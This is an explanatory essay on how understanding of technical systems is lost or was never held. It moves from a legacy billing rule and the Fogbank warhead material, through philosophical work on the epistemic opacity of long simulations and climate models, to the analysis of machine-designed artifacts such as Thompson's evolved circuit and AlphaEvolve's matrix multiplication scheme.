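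A comment from 1994 at the top of the file reads "RH reg 7 per agreement". She could not have learned from the code what the agreement was. In the company's archive, she finds a letter to a consumer council. The company had taken over a small supplier in region 7, fallen behind with the meter readings, and promised 8 percent off the usage charge on any bill covering more than 95 days, and the letter gives no end date for the discount.

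RH is Ruth Hale, a retired supervisor. She tells the programmer by phone that everyone expected the promise to last until the company had replaced the region's old meters, which it did in 2001. She adds that region 4 had a similar promise, which clerks applied by hand. The programmer had not known to ask about region 4, and nothing in the code would have led her to ask.

The company's lawyers will have to determine whether it can now stop the discount, and they will probably give more weight to the letter than to a memory from 30 years ago. If the letter had been thrown away and Hale had died, the programmer would still know exactly what the rule does and whom it affects. The company would then have to decide for itself whether to give the discount. It could reasonably do that, but it should record its reason as new, not as the reason from 1994.

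### What language models can add

A *language model*, an AI system trained on large amounts of text and usually code, can help with several of these steps. Given the billing rule, it could describe the rule in plain English, write tests for it, and suggest within seconds that the discount offsets the higher price. That suggestion would be as wrong as the programmer's, because a model that sees only the code has no more evidence about the agreement than she had. Its explanation needs the same checks, however confident it sounds.

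Los Alamos National Laboratory has built a tool called Terrier to search its classified records, which go back to the 1940s. Terrier's staff calculated that one person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue and index the records. At first, they interviewed weapons experts to map the important concepts and the links between them, then indexed documents to that map. The software that turned scanned pages into text often misread them, so the indexing was poor.

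In the past two years, the staff have rescanned documents with better software and used language models to produce summaries and keywords that weapons experts can review. Researchers can now query a chatbot that covers more than two million documents. It returns results from the documents instead of a general answer, so users can read the original text. This is the laboratory's own account, and it does not include how often Terrier misses a relevant document or gets a summary wrong.

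Jennifer Roos, the project's technical lead, says that most of the people who created the information are no longer there. Terrier can find what they wrote down, but the laboratory has already dealt with one case in which the written records were not enough.

### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a material in the W76, a warhead that the US Navy carries on submarine missiles. Its composition is secret, though outside experts think it is an aerogel, an extremely light solid full of tiny pores. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made it in the 1980s. In 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, began a programme to extend the W76's life and needed more Fogbank.

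GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) had lost the knowledge of how to make Fogbank, a material used in the W76 warhead. NNSA had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff with production expertise had retired or left. The old production facilities were gone except for a small pilot plant.

NNSA recognised the problem at the start. It planned to build a new facility early, practise in the pilot plant until then, and develop a substitute material in case Fogbank proved too difficult. None of this went as planned. The new facility opened about a year late, which halved the two years set aside for relearning the process. The agency moved money from the pilot plant to other weapons. When work at the plant resumed in 2004, it showed that certain techniques greatly affected the product's quality. NNSA dropped the substitute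 early on, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident that it could do so again. A review of an earlier warhead programme had warned that this assumption is often wrong.

In March 2007, NNSA found problems with its final batches of Fogbank. It made the material a priority across its laboratories and plants, in an effort known as "Code Blue", but still completed the first refurbished warhead a year late, in September 2008.

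GAO puts the cost overrun at $69 million:

| What the money was for | Cost |
|---|---|
| Solving the Fogbank production problems | $22 million |
| Developing the substitute material | $23 million |
| Keeping the warhead assembly plant ready while it waited | $24 million |

The $92 million total in some popular accounts counts the cost of the substitute twice. Lost knowledge also did not cause the whole overrun. GAO points out that the facility's delay in opening almost exactly matched the programme's one-year delay, and it attributes the late opening to an unrealistic schedule, a dispute over safety rules, and a programme manager who lacked the authority to settle it.

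NNSA rejected GAO's description. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reprints answers in which the agency says it "did not lose the recipe" but concedes that retirements made the work harder. NNSA was defending its own record, but the two accounts differ less than they seem to. According to TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, which quotes a 2009 article in a Los Alamos journal, staff rebuilt the process from historical records after most of the original personnel were no longer available. They evidently had something like a recipe, but the product didn't work properly when they followed it in the new facility.

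The new Fogbank was too pure. The original purification process had left behind an impurity that slightly altered the material's structure, and a later stage of production depended on that alteration. The modern process removed more of the impurity. Once investigators traced the fault to this, the team worked out how much of the impurity was needed, added it in a separate step, and monitored the amount.

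The original makers very probably did not know this. They had never documented the impurity's role, tested for the impurity or controlled its amount. If they had known that too little would spoil the product, they would have had good reason to set a minimum. They also recorded production failures like the new team's, which suggests that the amount sometimes fell too low for them too and that they did not find out why. This evidence is not conclusive, since few records survive and much about the process is secret. Someone at Y-12 may have suspected that the impurity mattered and never written it down.

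The Fogbank case therefore involved two kinds of missing knowledge. The practical skill of making Fogbank was lost understanding. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi (1995) call such skill *tacit knowledge* and warn that it can die out if nobody passes it on. People can sometimes recreate it, as some archaeologists believe they have done with the making of stone tools, but not simply by copying the original. The role of the impurity was never-held understanding. Nobody had known that the process worked because the old purification happened to leave enough of the impurity behind.

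Microsoft (2016), in a magazine column for software developers, uses Fogbank to show that even a major investment in documentation can't capture everything. Nobody could have documented the impurity's role, because nobody knew about it. Retired staff might have remembered how they purified the ingredients, and a team that copied their method exactly would probably have made usable Fogbank without learning anything about the impurity. But if asked whether a cleaner ingredient would do any harm, the retired staff would probably have said no.

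## Checking computations that are too long for anyone to follow

The engineers who remade Fogbank were missing one fact, and could make the material work once they had it. With a long computation, there may be no missing fact to find. Even if all the programmers are still available and every line of code is documented, they may be unable to follow a run from start to finish because it has too many steps.

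Suppose a program adds up all the whole numbers from 1 to a trillion. Anyone who can add can check any one of the additions, and the method holds no secrets. But a person who read one addition a second, without sleeping, would need

1,000,000,000,000 seconds ÷ 31,557,600 seconds per year ≈ 31,700 years.

A processor that does a billion additions a second finishes a trillion of them in about 17 minutes. A million people could divide up those additions and, reading one a second without stopping, get through them all in under 12 days, but each person would know only a millionth of the run.

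### Humphreys's two definitions

Philosophers usually discuss this problem using two definitions that Humphreys gave in 2009. They concern a process, a knower X and, in one case, a time t:

- The process is *epistemically opaque* to X at t exactly when X does not know, at t, all of its epistemically relevant elements.
- The process is *essentially epistemically opaque* to X exactly when X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all of them.

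"Process" here means a run of a program, not its code. Humphreys holds that code is a simulation only while it is running. So a programmer can know the code thoroughly and still find its runs opaque.

Only the weaker definition includes a time. A programmer may learn more about a process within a week, but her nature presumably stays the same. Because of the word "all", one unknown element is enough to satisfy the weaker definition.

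It is harder to say which elements are "epistemically relevant". According to Humphreys, this depends on the kind of process, and even then people can differ. In a mathematical proof, one reader may need a step that another finds too trivial to include. Beisbart sees a dilemma. A scientist may be able to know all the elements if each is a large piece of the computation, such as the whole state of the model at one time. If each is a single addition, there are too many to know, but it is doubtful that every addition is relevant.

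*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek 2018) suggests treating the computation as an argument for its result. The relevant elements are then the steps of the justification, and the process is opaque to anyone who cannot access and check every step. Beisbart accepts that this avoids the dilemma. Nobody can check all of a long run by hand, however it is divided up.

Durán and Formanek, like Zednik, take "impossible" to mean impossible in practice, since it is logically possible for a person to read a trillion steps. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, agrees that opacity is essential only to the extent that the knower has no realistic way past her limits. On this reading, the adding program is essentially opaque to people, although nothing about it is mysterious.

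### Whether better engineering would help

Newman (2015), in *Epistemic Opacity, Confirmation Holism and Technical Debt*, blames the opacity of simulations on poor software engineering. Good engineers divide a program into components with clear boundaries, so that they can find and correct an error in one without reading the rest. Newman cites a study of a large, long-lived system in which faults that crossed component boundaries took more than 20 times as many changes to correct as faults within one component. The boundary-crossing faults were also six to eight times more likely to persist from one release to the next.

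If Newman is right, much of the opacity of old simulations comes from lost understanding. Whoever took a shortcut to get the model running knew what it was for, but left the design too tangled for a successor to understand. Design recovery might then help, and better habits would have prevented the problem.

Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also creates opacity, because programmers hide details from one another on purpose. Someone who uses a ready-made sorting function doesn't see how it sorts, and can't relate her program to what happens physically in the machine. This is true but not a strong reply, because she can usually open the function and read the hidden details. A better reply is that dividing the adding program into components would still leave a trillion additions.

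Newman accepts that nobody can check every possible path through a large program, but he thinks nobody needs to if the program is well designed. He is largely right about repairs, since someone can fix one component without following the whole run. He is also right to object when Humphreys describes computers as superior authorities, because being hard to check does not make a computation more trustworthy. But he hasn't shown that good design would let anyone explain why a long run gave the result it did.

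It is also unclear how far modellers can follow his advice. Lenhard (2018), in *Holism, or the erosion of modularity*, argues that they cannot entirely avoid kludges, tuning (adjusting a model's settings until its output looks right) or parameterization (using a simple formula for a process that the model can't represent in detail). These tend to blur the boundaries between components. If Lenhard is right, some of this blurring comes from the nature of the work and not from carelessness.

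### Degrees, connections and the limits of the knower

In *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, San Pedro argues that opacity comes in degrees rather than being all or nothing. His example is a pendulum. Scientists solve its equation of motion for wide swings with a program that works in small steps. For small swings, they can replace the sine of the angle with the angle itself, which gives a simpler equation with an exact one-line solution. San Pedro concludes that expert knowledge can reduce a simulation's opacity and sometimes remove it. He admits that this knowledge might itself be opaque, in which case the opacity would only have moved from the simulation to the expert's knowledge.

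The adding program has a shortcut too. The sum of the whole numbers from 1 to *n* is *n*(*n* + 1)/2, so anyone can work out that the total is 500,000,000,000,500,000,000,000. But the formula doesn't make the program's run any shorter. San Pedro shows that people can sometimes do without an opaque process, but not that they can follow it. Humphreys had already allowed for this when he wrote that the opacity between a model and its application would disappear if someone found exact solutions, though nobody has such a solution for the climate.

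Beisbart objects that Humphreys's definition of opacity is about steps and leaves out understanding. He imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who can check every step without seeing why the result arose. He also mentions the Game of Life, in which a few simple rules switch the squares of a grid on and off. People can learn the rules in a minute but find it very hard to understand how particular patterns come about. These examples are a good argument against treating Humphreys's definition as covering everything people call opacity. They do not count against Humphreys's claim about long runs, and Beisbart agrees that the number of computations is part of what makes simulations hard to understand.

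Alvarado goes further and argues that some opacity has nothing to do with the knower's limits. A cosmic ray that flips a bit during a run might be such a case, because if nothing records the flip, even a much cleverer person could not work out afterwards which bit it was. But the opacity of a long computation does depend on the reader's limits. Someone who could read a billion additions a second would get through the adding program in 17 minutes. So if Alvarado's argument succeeds, not all opacity comes from the knower's limits, but Humphreys's account of long computations can stand.

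### Long runs of old code

Climate models have a long history and run long computations. A model of the atmosphere's general circulation can have several million lines of code (Jebeile and Crucifix 2020, *Multi-model ensembles in climate science*), and it still represents the climate only approximately. Lenhard and Winsberg (2010) argue in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism* that such models are subject to *confirmation holism*. When the output disagrees with the data, scientists can't trace the failure to one part of the model, so they have to accept or reject the whole model.

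Newman summarises the three causes that they give:

- Components for different parts of the climate interact continually, so it is hard to draw clean boundaries between them (*fuzzy modularity*).
- Programmers have added kludges.
- Models inherit features from earlier models that are hard to change (*generative entrenchment*).

Suppose a climate model's clouds reflect too much sunlight, which makes its temperature half a degree too low, and an old setting in the ocean component makes it half a degree too high. The two errors cancel, so the temperature comes out right. A scientist who corrects only the clouds will make the output worse, and may conclude that her correction was wrong.

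Several kinds of opacity make this hard for her to sort out. The run is too long for her to follow. The reason for the ocean setting may have been lost, in which case a retired colleague could be the best person to ask. Perhaps nobody ever knew that the two errors cancelled.

How often scientists can untangle such cases is an empirical question. *Fixing high ECS models* (2022) discusses a possible test. Several recent models put the climate's sensitivity (the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide) outside the range scientists had estimated from earlier models, and finding out why has not been easy. But O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, argues that scientists do succeed in diagnosing model errors, perhaps because they have a working knowledge of their models that they can't fully put into words. O'Loughlin recommends that scientists state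 in advance which errors they expect and build up a list of known ones. If O'Loughlin is right, Lenhard and Winsberg have good grounds for calling such analysis extremely difficult, but not for ruling it out.

### Checks that do not require following the steps

Engineers and scientists who can't follow a computation test it in other ways. They usually distinguish *verification*, checking whether the program solves the model's equations accurately enough, from *validation*, checking whether the model represents the real system well enough for its purpose.

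Verification means checking that the code carries out the intended algorithm and that the algorithm's output is close to the true solution of the equations. To check the output, scientists can run the program on a *known limiting case*, a special case with an exact solution. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that scientists often use simulations because they have no exact solution for the cases that interest them. They can also do a *convergence test*, in which they make the time steps or the grid finer and see whether the output settles down.

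For validation, scientists compare the output with measurements. If they have few measurements of the whole system, they may be able to compare parts of the model with experiments. The philosopher Wendy Parker, whose work the encyclopedia discusses, complains that much of this does little more than put output and observations side by side. She wants modellers to ask whether the simulation would have been unlikely to give this result if the hypothesis were false.

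*Robustness checks* involve changing the structure of a model to see which results survive. Durán and Formanek describe a comparison by Ajelli and colleagues of two simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy, one representing individual people and the other representing populations linked by travel. The simulated epidemics peaked at nearly the same time, but the one in the population model reached 5 to 10 percent more of the population. The researchers attributed this difference to that model's assumption that people mix evenly. Both simulations started from the same initial conditions, so their agreement on timing could not reveal a mistake in those conditions.

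Verification and validation are not always separate in practice. According to the encyclopedia, Eric Winsberg points out that modellers sometimes choose equations partly because they cancel errors introduced by the grid. The output may then match the data because two mistakes offset each other, as in the example of the clouds and the ocean.

### A convergence check on a pendulum

San Pedro's pendulum is simple enough to show how these checks work. Suppose someone pulls a weight on a 9.8-metre rod 1 radian (about 57.3 degrees) to one side and lets go. A program has to calculate where the weight will be two seconds later.

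The program divides the two seconds into steps of *h* seconds. In each step, the angle changes by as much as it did in the previous step, minus a correction for gravity:

next angle = current angle + (current angle − previous angle) − *h*² × sin(current angle).

(The angles are in radians, and the first step, which starts from rest, uses half the correction. With a rod of this length, gravity divided by length is about 1, so it drops out of the formula.) After two seconds, the weight has passed the lowest point and is rising on the other side.

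| Length of step | Number of steps | Degrees past the lowest point | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2 | 22.281 | |
| 0.5 seconds | 4 | 18.583 | 3.698 |
| 0.25 seconds | 8 | 17.798 | 0.785 |
| 0.125 seconds | 16 | 17.607 | 0.191 |

The last change is about a quarter of the one before, which is what mathematicians expect from this method when the steps are short enough. If the changes keep shrinking like this, the remaining ones will add up to

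0.191 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 0.191/3 ≈ 0.064 degrees,

and the answer will settle at about 17.54 degrees. Nobody has to read the individual steps to see this, and the same reasoning would apply if there were a trillion of them.

The small-swing formula gives a known limiting case to check the program against. For a weight released at 1 degree, the formula puts it 0.416 degrees past the lowest point after two seconds. The program, run with its shortest step, gives 0.417 degrees.

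After these two checks, it is reasonable to believe that the program solves *some* equation accurately and that it is right about small swings. But if the programmer had mistakenly typed the angle instead of its sine, the answers for the wide swing would still have settled, with the changes shrinking in almost the same way, but at the wrong value of 23.84 degrees. The small-swing test would not have caught the mistake either, because at 1 degree the angle and its sine are almost equal. Parker's question would have been useful here, since both tests were likely to succeed even if the program was wrong.

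A different limiting case would have exposed the error. A rod balanced exactly upright should stay there, because the sine of 180 degrees is zero, but the faulty program would show it falling.

Even the correct program only solves its equation. The equation leaves out air resistance, so anyone who wants to know how a real weight behaves in a stairwell has to measure one.

None of these checks explains why the answer is 17.54 degrees and not 23.84, but the equation does. The sine of a wide angle is smaller than the angle, so gravity pulls the weight back less strongly than the small-swing formula assumes, and the weight travels less far in two seconds.

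Beisbart thinks scientists can know, in outline, a similar explanation of a climate model's result. They know the model's starting state and its laws, and verification gives them reason to believe that the program works as intended. Together, these explain why the model produced that result. But the scientists still fail his test of understanding, because they can't work out in their heads how a different formula for clouds would have affected the result.

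Convergence tests are also much harder for climate models. Halving the grid spacing in all three directions, and the time step with it, multiplies the work by 16. Doing this three times, as in the table, multiplies it by 4,096. A finer grid may also directly represent some clouds that the coarser grid could only replace with a formula. If scientists then switch off the formula, they are no longer testing the same model.

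### Trusting a process that nobody can follow

Durán and Formanek argue that checks of this kind can justify believing a simulation's results. They call their view *computational reliabilism*, after the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In Goldman's example, a good cup of coffee from a reliable espresso machine makes it likely that the next cup will be good too, which isn't true of a lucky cup from an unreliable machine. Similarly, scientists can be justified in believing the result of a reliable simulation even though they can't follow its steps.

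Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable: verification and validation, robustness checks, the past successes and failures of the techniques it uses, and expert knowledge. They consider expert knowledge weak on its own, and verification and validation much stronger. But they concede that climate scientists have to rely largely on expert knowledge because data for validation are scarce.

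Durán and Formanek also ask for more than Goldman, whose theory doesn't require a person to have reasons to think a process is reliable, as long as it is. They require a scientist who relies on a check to have reasons for trusting it. For example, a simulation that places people at random on a map depends on its random-number generator, so somebody has to test the generator. That test may itself need checking, and Durán and Formanek say they can't tell where this chain ends. This is a gap in their theory, but it matters less in practice, because scientists can concentrate on the links they have a particular reason to doubt.

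People can be justified in believing a result without following every step. Otherwise, nobody could justifiably trust the adding program's total, even after comparing it with the formula.

Durán and Formanek have a harder time explaining why a good track record should count under new conditions. If someone checks 300 results chosen at random and finds all of them right, the program probably fails less than 1 percent of the time. With a failure rate of 1 percent, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. But this estimate applies to future results only if they resemble the ones checked. For example, the two-digit counter in the bank's old program worked for 99 payments and failed on the hundredth.

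According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers John Symons and Jack Horner argue that ordinary statistics can't describe how errors are distributed in software. A program may contain instructions for a rare condition that no test has triggered, and successful runs under other conditions give no evidence that those instructions are correct. The only sure method would be to test every path, which Symons and Horner consider hopeless for a program with more than 100 million paths. A program with 27 independent yes-or-no branches exceeds that number. Alvarado adds that complex simulations are often new, or combine their parts in new ways, so the simulation as a whole may have no track record.

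Durán and Formanek acknowledge that a method with a good record in one field can be unreliable in a very different one, so the objection limits their view more than it refutes it. Doboszewski and Elder accept such a limit. They call an opaque method reliable only under a specified range of conditions, and they want independent checks from other methods.

Climate scientists often can't stay within such a range, because they want to know about a future with more carbon dioxide than anyone has measured in the air. They need some reason to think that a model that has worked so far will keep working. They have one for the parts based on laws of physics, such as the conservation of energy, which will hold in a warmer atmosphere too. A cloud formula tuned to match twentieth-century weather is less certain to hold. The scientists can at least tell these parts of the model apart, which nobody can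 do at the outset with the weights of a trained neural network.

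## Analysing devices and algorithms that an automated search designed

Climate modellers know what each formula in their program stands for, even if they can't follow a run. There may be nobody who knows even that about a *machine-designed artifact*, meaning a device, algorithm or program designed by an automated search or an AI system. People decide what the search should look for and how to score its results, but they don't choose the design, so the first person to understand it has to work it out from the finished product.

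### A circuit that tells two tones apart

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a circuit that Thompson obtained without designing it. He used a reconfigurable chip, which contains a grid of small components called cells. Software can change what each cell does and which neighbours it takes input from by writing bits into the chip's memory. Thompson used a corner of the chip measuring 10 by 10 cells. Configuring this corner takes 1,800 bits, so the number of possible configurations has 542 digits.

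The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, holding its output high for one and low for the other. Both tones were square waves, which switch between high and low. The 1 kHz tone stayed high for 500 microseconds at a time and the 10 kHz tone for 50. An engineer would normally time these pulses with a clock or external components, but Thompson provided neither. Each cell reacts in less than 5 nanoseconds, so even the shorter pulse lasts at least 10,000 times as long as a cell's reaction.

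He left the design to a *genetic algorithm*, a search that imitates natural selection. It started with 50 random configurations. It loaded each one onto the real chip, played ten half-second bursts of tone, and scored the configuration by how much its average output differed between the two tones. The best configuration went into the next generation unchanged. The algorithm filled the other 49 places by copying or combining configurations, chosen mostly from the better ones, and flipping an average of two or three bits in each result.

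None of the first 50 showed any ability to do the task. After 220 generations, the best circuit mostly copied its input to its output. By generation 3,500 it looked right on an oscilloscope, apart from rare spikes that disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson stopped at generation 5,000. At five seconds per test, the tests alone took

50 × 5,000 × 5 seconds ≈ 14.5 days.

When the search ended, he had a working circuit but did not know how it measured time.

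### Taking the circuit apart

Thompson first had to find out which cells mattered. A program picked a cell at random, *clamped* it by fixing its output at 0 or 1, and tested the circuit again. If the circuit did worse, the program released the cell. Otherwise it left the clamp in place and tried another. Some cells had effects too small for the program to detect individually, but clamping several of them together made the circuit noticeably worse. Thompson dealt with these cells by watching the oscilloscope for several minutes after each clamp.

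Only 32 cells turned out to matter. Some of them had no connected path to the output, yet clamping one of these crippled the circuit. Thompson suggested that such cells might affect their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetically.

He and a colleague, Layzell, later made a much fuller analysis. They drew the circuit as a logic diagram, temporarily assuming that every cell was an ordinary gate that outputs 0 or 1. The diagram had three parts, A, B and C, each containing loops in which a signal could travel back and affect itself. In this diagram, a high input breaks every loop in A and B. An OR gate, for example, outputs 1 whenever one of its inputs is 1, so its other inputs then have no effect. A and B should settle within 20 nanoseconds of the input going high and stay unchanged until it goes low again.

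Part C contains the loop that supplies the output, so the researchers watched the output closely while sending in single pulses. It changed only after a pulse ended, switching high after a short pulse and low after a long one, in each case within 200 nanoseconds. Part C was also still during the pulse. The whole circuit therefore appeared inactive for the pulse's 50 or 500 microseconds, yet it then responded correctly to the pulse's length.

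Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe and looked for hidden activity. The chip's power consumption fell to its resting level during a pulse. They routed internal signals to an outside pin one at a time, which sometimes stopped the circuit from working. When it kept working, they saw no activity during pulses, and they observed at least one signal from every loop. Spikes too short to show up at the pin might still have been circulating, so they built a detector for them out of two spare cells, and it found none.

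A computer simulation of the circuit never reproduced its behaviour, and neither did a copy built from separate chips with the relative delays matched as closely as possible. These failures suggested that the timing depended on some physical property of the original chip that was missing from both the simulation and the copy. The simulation did confirm that the circuit settles within a few tens of nanoseconds.

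Thompson and Layzell also went back through the search to the first ancestor that responded to frequency at all. After a pulse, its output oscillated at one of two rates, depending on how long the pulse had lasted. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the slower rate. The two circuits had identical logic diagrams and differed only in details such as the source of an input that a cell didn't use. Because they had the same loops, their different behaviour was more evidence against circulating spikes. The oscillations also gave Thompson and Layzell something to look for in the final circuit, and they found similar ones inside part A.

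### How much they could explain

When a pulse ends, part A starts to oscillate in one of two ways, and parts B and C turn the difference in the first 100 nanoseconds into a steady output. Thompson and Layzell reproduced that stage in a simulation. That stage depends on exact delays in the wires from A to the other parts. The puzzling cells all lie on or next to those wires, and changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells. This explained the cells better than Thompson's earlier suggestions had.

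They could not explain how the length of the pulse affects A's starting state. They ruled out circuit activity, heating of the chip by its own current, and *metastability*, in which a component hovers between 0 and 1. Their best guess was that some unintended store of electric charge slowly fills or empties during the pulse, but they could not be sure.

By the test Beisbart takes from Hills, they understood one stage of the circuit but not another. They could say what a longer delay between A and B would do, but not which change to the chip would alter A's starting state and so make the circuit confuse the tones.

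The partial explanation was still useful. A circuit with no clock might work for months and then start behaving differently, which a five-second test would not reveal. Thompson and Layzell concluded that such a failure was highly unlikely in this circuit, because every high half of the input wave returns it to the same logic state. They could conclude this without knowing how the timing worked.

They had less reason to trust the circuit under other conditions. It did worse on another chip of the same type. It worked over the range of about 10°C that the chip had experienced during the search, but when Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, the output for the faster tone began to drop out briefly.

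### Working without parts or an author

Thompson and Layzell thought that some of their tools had more in common with neuroscience than with electronic engineering. Engineers build circuits and programs from parts with separate jobs, so someone who analyses one later can look for those parts. Thompson's search scored circuits only on their overall behaviour, so the scoring did not reward keeping jobs separate.

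An analyst could label regions of the circuit A, B and C, but the delay in a wire between them also affected the circuit's behaviour, and a cell could matter because of its position. On a logic diagram, the puzzling cells would have appeared to do nothing. Neuroscientists have a similar problem with brains, and clamping a cell resembles their practice of disabling a region to see what the animal can no longer do. In both cases, the result shows that the part is needed but doesn't show what it does.

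Nobody chose the individual connections in an evolved circuit, so there is no designer to ask why a connection is there. If Thompson and Layzell had searched their files for the reason behind a particular connection, they would have found only that configurations containing it had scored well enough to survive. Some connections did nothing useful. Thompson could, however, explain why the circuit had no clock, because he had decided to leave it out.

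The search instead left a record of ancestors and variants. A mechanism may be easier to see in an early ancestor, before later generations have adjusted it. Comparing that ancestor with its predecessor can also isolate the change that made it work, but only if somebody saved the intermediate designs. When Thompson moved the final population to another region of the chip, the best circuit did about 7 percent worse, but another member of the population came within 0.1 percent of a perfect score. The second circuit evidently relied less on whatever the first had used in its old position, and an analyst could compare these two variants.

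### Whether anyone can explain AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve also searches by mutation and selection, but it mutates computer code. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the system keeps a population of programs. A language model alters some of the better ones, and an evaluator, which the user typically supplies, scores the results. Users also write a description of the problem and a starting program. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would guide the system to valid solutions. The experts could explain those choices to a successor, whether or not they can explain the resulting program.

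AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns the multiplication of matrices. Multiplying two 2 by 2 matrices in the usual way takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, by multiplying sums and differences and then combining the products. For example, to find the top right entry of

(1 2; 3 4) × (5 6; 7 8),

the usual method computes 1 × 6 + 2 × 8 = 22. Strassen's method computes 1 × (6 − 8) = −2 and (1 + 2) × 8 = 24, which also add up to 22. This looks like no saving, but both products appear again in other entries.

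The method also works when each entry is itself a matrix, so applying it twice multiplies 4 by 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. Google DeepMind (2025) announced a scheme that needs only 48 for matrices of complex numbers. The saving grows when the scheme is applied repeatedly. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, five rounds take 48⁵ multiplications instead of 49⁵, about 10 percent fewer. The company's white paper, *AlphaEvolve*, reports improvements to 14 schemes of this kind.

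*About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result* points out that Shmuel Winograd already had a formula with 48 multiplications in 1968. But his formula requires that *a* × *b* equal *b* × *a*, which generally fails when *a* and *b* are matrices, so it doesn't work when applied repeatedly in this way.

Google DeepMind explains that AlphaEvolve designed many components of an optimisation program, in changes that took 15 mutations, and that this program, rather than AlphaEvolve's language models, found the scheme of 48 products. The result may still be explainable, even though a language model altered the program for reasons that nobody knows and the program adjusted numbers until they worked.

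But anyone with algebra software can multiply out the scheme's 48 products and confirm that they give the right answer for every pair of matrices. This check establishes what the scheme does far more firmly than any test could establish what Thompson's circuit does.

Mathematicians outside the company soon explained much of how the algorithm works. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, found that all 48 terms come from two "seeds" and a group of 32 symmetries, operations that rearrange the terms but leave the whole scheme unchanged. Applying the symmetries to one seed produces 32 terms, and applying them to the other produces the remaining 16. A wallpaper can be described in a similar way, by a small piece of the pattern and the rule for repeating it.

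This allowed them to improve the scheme by removing its complex numbers. They needed a change of coordinates that would make every term free of complex numbers, but because of the symmetries, they had to check only the two seeds and the four operations that generate the group. They found such a change, and the scheme now works with ordinary fractions.

*A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) presents a variant of the algorithm with better numerical accuracy. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives one that needs 204 additions, subtractions and scalings besides its 48 multiplications, compared with 1,216 if Dumas and colleagues' first version were programmed directly. Naur would count the ability to make such changes as a sign that people have a theory of the algorithm.

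Mathematicians can only partly explain the matrix multiplication scheme that AlphaEvolve found. Dumas and colleagues say that little is known about where symmetries of this kind come from. That is also true of several schemes that people found, including Strassen's, so the gap is mostly in the mathematics rather than a result of using AlphaEvolve. The 15 mutations that led to the scheme may have no explanation yet, though an analyst with the saved programs could test what each one contributed. Explaining why the language model proposed them would require studying the model's weights.

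### A learning rule and a collection of detectors

Other products of search are harder to explain, partly because of their form. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind searched for a rule that tells a game-playing program how to learn from rewards. People usually write such rules, but here the rule was a neural network, which the search adjusted according to how well many game-playing programs learned from it. The resulting rule outperformed established ones on a standard set of Atari games and also worked on games not used in the search.

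The researchers then examined the rule themselves. It makes programs learn predictions whose meaning nobody specified in advance. These predictions changed shortly before rewards and before shifts in how strongly the program favoured one move over others. The rule also used later predictions to correct earlier ones, a familiar idea in this field. These findings describe what information the rule picks up and one way it uses that information, but they don't amount to a formula, because the rule consists of a network's weights.

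Gravitational-wave detectors measure tiny stretches of space by sending laser light between mirrors. *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2025) reports dozens of layouts, found by automated search, that outperformed the best human designs in simulation. These layouts should be easier for physicists to understand because they use familiar components, such as mirrors and lasers, with standard equations. The researchers worked out the ideas behind some of the layouts and published the collection for others to study. Nobody has built these detectors, so the explanations so far cover only how they work in simulation.

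### A disproof that mathematicians could read

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He got many such pairs from a square grid. The distance 5 is common on a grid because 25 is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4², so each point well inside the grid has 12 others at that distance. Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size makes those distances one unit, and replacing 25 with a number that is a sum of two squares in more ways gives more pairs. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, and specifically that the maximum number of pairs grows more slowly than *n*^1.01, *n*^1.001 or any other fixed power of *n* above 1.

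In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter version of the model's proof, followed by comments from each of nine mathematicians.

The proof starts from Erdős's grid. Mathematicians can treat a grid point as a number of the form *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1, and they can replace this number system with many others. The model took numbers below a fixed size from a sequence of ever larger systems. Existing theorems guarantee that a suitable sequence exists. The more natural approach is to take more and more numbers from a single system. Will Sawin shows that this leads back to Erdős's result whichever system one chooses, so trying it gives no reason to expect that changing the system would help.

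The nine mathematicians could simplify the model's argument as well as check it. It relied on several prime numbers at once, but Sawin noticed that one was enough. The argument also used a slightly more awkward family of number systems than necessary. Alon and colleagues say the reason is unclear, although one line of the model's written reasoning mentions "nuisances" with the simpler family. The version they print proves that the number of pairs can grow faster than *n* to a power about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ above 1. Senger (2026), in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*, reports that Sawin soon raised the power to 1.014114. The best known upper limit on this power is still 4/3.

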